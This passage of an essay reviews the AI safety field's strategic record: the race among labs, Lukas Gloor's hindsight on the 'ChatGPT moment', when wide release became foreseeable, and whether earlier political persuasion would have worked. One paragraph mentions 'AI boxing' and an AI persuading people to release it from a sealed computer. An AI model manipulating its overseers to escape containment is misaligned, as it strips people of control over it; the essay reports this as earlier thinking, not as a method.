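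Such a pact would also have needed to bind other companies. On one index of AI capability, a Meta model was one point behind Anthropic's best in July 2024, and a model from Musk's xAI caught up with one of OpenAI's leading models a year later. Safety advocates had already lost several fights inside OpenAI, including the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, whom most of the staff supported. The reply suggests counting supporters before starting another fight, and recruiting more first if, for example, winning would take half the staff and only 5% are supporters.

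Dai's alternative has problems too. The defender of MIRI pointed out that existing geniuses have done more to advance AI than to make it safe. A world with more of them might reach the same danger sooner.

These objections weaken the claim that a different strategy would have prevented the race, but they don't excuse the failure to look for one, since nobody could know that every alternative was hopeless without examining a few. They also apply less to decisions that didn't depend on a grand strategy. For example, a safety researcher could decline to work on WebGPT without having a plan for controlling Meta. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with more power until they have explained why this happens.

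### Gloor's "ChatGPT moment"

The wide release of AI is a better test of foresight, because one of the people who missed it, the researcher Lukas Gloor, tried to work out when he should have seen it coming. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (May 2024), he looked back at developments that had surprised him and felt that he could have foreseen them with a little more effort, but added, "Maybe this is hindsight bias".

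His first example was the Covid pandemic, when he expected countries with lockdowns to do much better than countries without them. The difference was smaller than he predicted because people who read about crowded hospitals stayed at home without an order, which he hadn't considered.

He had made two similar mistakes about AI. He didn't expect a product like ChatGPT to make people who had ignored AI suddenly feel how fast it was improving, which made it much easier to ask governments for serious policies. He also didn't expect companies to give the public increasingly general AI systems and connect them to the internet. Earlier writers had spent a lot of time on "AI boxing", keeping a powerful AI on a sealed computer, and on how the AI might persuade people to let it out. But companies connected their AI systems to the internet themselves because customers wanted it.

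As far as Gloor knew, nobody had described the situation that followed, in which companies test their models for danger but no law or agreement requires them to stop a release if the results are bad. If people had foreseen this, they could have started work earlier on shared tests that would trigger an industry-wide slowdown.

Gloor thinks these mistakes all happen because forecasters predict a number well but forget that the thing they are predicting will change how people behave. They end up with an "incongruent" picture of the future, in which hospitals overflow while restaurants stay full, or a machine converses fluently and nobody outside the field is impressed. He suggests writing detailed scenarios, because such contradictions are easier to notice in a story than in a growth rate.

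Gloor acknowledges that ten years earlier, many people expected AI to go from unimpressive to world-changing too quickly for a product like ChatGPT to appear in between. He thinks it would be asking a lot to expect anyone to have singled out today's language models before GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. But he thinks a ChatGPT moment became foreseeable "as a possibility at the very least" somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which followed in mid-2020, and he is sure many people did see it coming.

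### Checking the date

Gloor chose these dates in 2024, when he already knew what had happened. Older records give some idea of whether he was right.

Christiano argued in a February 2018 essay that AI would transform the economy gradually, with weaker systems having large effects before superhuman ones arrived. His *What failure looks like*, published a year later, also assumed that AI would already be in wide use. The gradual view was still controversial in September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the 2018 essay.

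Some people inside the companies had a more specific picture. Ngo reports that Amodei wrote a long internal document around 2018 arguing that deep learning would keep improving with more computing power. The closest public equivalents are a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton and a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model with which people could have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". The same year, Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away, though Ngo remembers that almost nobody there agreed.

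| Part of the prediction | Early record | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve gradually | Christiano, February 2018 | Yes |
| Deep learning will keep improving with scale | Amodei's document, about 2018 | No, but similar essays appeared in 2019 and 2020 |
| People will converse with a language model | Amodei's remark to Hao, 2019 | Hao quoted it in a later book |
| A company will sell general AI over the internet | OpenAI announced such a service for GPT-3 in June 2020 | Yes |
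| The public will be startled | Headlines when OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes, on a small scale |

By June 2020 an outsider could have put the prediction together from public sources. This supports Gloor's dating, at least for commercial release. In 2018, an outsider who took Christiano's essay seriously could already have predicted commercial release, since companies usually sell useful products.

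There is less evidence that anyone foresaw the public reaction. The headlines about GPT-2 showed that a language model could make news, but none of these texts predicts that one would change what governments were willing to consider. Somebody may well have predicted this on a forum or in a private conversation in 2019 or 2020, and only a thorough search of those years could rule that out. Until someone does that search, Gloor's remark that nobody described the whole situation is best treated as a report of what he had read.

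Neglecting wide release was reasonable while most people in the field expected a sudden jump to superhuman ability, because a secret project that made such a jump would have no earlier product to sell. The neglect became debatable in 2018 and was a small mistake after June 2020. By then the field had at least 135 researchers, and under the allocation rule a hypothesis with a 3% weight would get about three of them (0.03 × (135 + 2) − 1 = 3.1). Those three could have begun designing the tests and triggers that Gloor wanted. Anthropic didn't publish its policy on when to restrict dangerous models until September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

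Three years of preparation might have achieved little, since companies can abandon their promises. Anthropic weakened some of its own in 2026. But the work would have required few resources, and rules that governments could enforce would have taken the longest to prepare.

### Could anyone have been persuaded earlier?

Three of the 17 experts interviewed in 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* said the AI safety movement had underestimated what public support and policy could achieve. For a long time, most people in the movement had considered governance a dead end. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to distrust of governments, too little faith that people can coordinate, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore suspected people had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was the technical work they happened to enjoy.

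The other 14 of the 17 interviewees didn't necessarily disagree, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. The interviews also took place after ChatGPT's release, when the value of public support was much easier to see.

One reader of the interviews defended the early researchers' technical focus as possibly "rational and correct at the time". The reader wrote that these researchers were nerds with political ability perhaps 1.5 standard deviations below average, which, taken literally, would put a typical one behind about 93% of the population. In the reader's view, they would probably have failed at politics and might have caused several more disasters like the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which the reader blamed for OpenAI. People with political skills joined later, and the reader thought that may have been the right time to start political work.

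The figure is a guess, but the argument has some force, since a field should consider what its members are good at. But it is a better reason to avoid lobbying than to avoid studying politics. A small group of mathematicians could have paid a political scientist to study how earlier campaigns against dangerous technologies succeeded. They could also have tried to recruit people with the skills they lacked, which is harder when newcomers hear that politics is hopeless.

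In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says early AI safety researchers made a clear mistake by not emphasising that alignment might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development. He also believes that MIRI's plan to build AI made it harder for calls for a pause to get attention. A commenter found this plausible but asked for examples. MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and communication in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT. That is a fairly quick response to new evidence, though Dai complains that people who changed their minds about a pause haven't publicly admitted their earlier mistake.

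By late 2026 the European Union could restrict general-purpose AI models and fine their makers, and California had a law on the safety of the most advanced models. In the American midterm elections that November, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters were reacting to products they used and bills they paid that did not exist in 2010, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a theoretical argument about superintelligence.

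The limited evidence from that period suggests that persuasion would have been difficult. The 2009 AAAI panel studied the arguments for months and remained sceptical. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* notes that the field's ideas were hard to spread before experiments supported them, and that even in 2024 they hadn't convinced Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory. It was therefore reasonable to put little effort into a mass campaign in 2010.

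It was less reasonable to be unprepared when people did start listening. In a well-known 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable to treat the danger as urgent. Gloor thinks ChatGPT proved this wrong in at least one important respect, although experts still disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who accepted the essay without checking it had no reason to prepare for such an event. Ben Cottier, another of the 17 experts, thought the field should have had clearer arguments and answers ready for when AI risk became mainstream. Between 2020 and 2022 a few people could have drafted policies and tested explanations on ordinary voters. Not doing so was a mistake, even though nobody could have known when public attention would come.

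Even then, persuading governments could have backfired. Ngo says that trying to make the American government take AGI much more seriously may repeat the field's old mistakes, because a government that believes AGI is near may decide to build it first. The reply to him describes government action as one of the few ways to restrain companies like xAI. But Musk and Altman responded to warnings about AI by founding OpenAI, so anyone who says the field should have warned governments sooner has to explain why governments would have responded with regulation instead.
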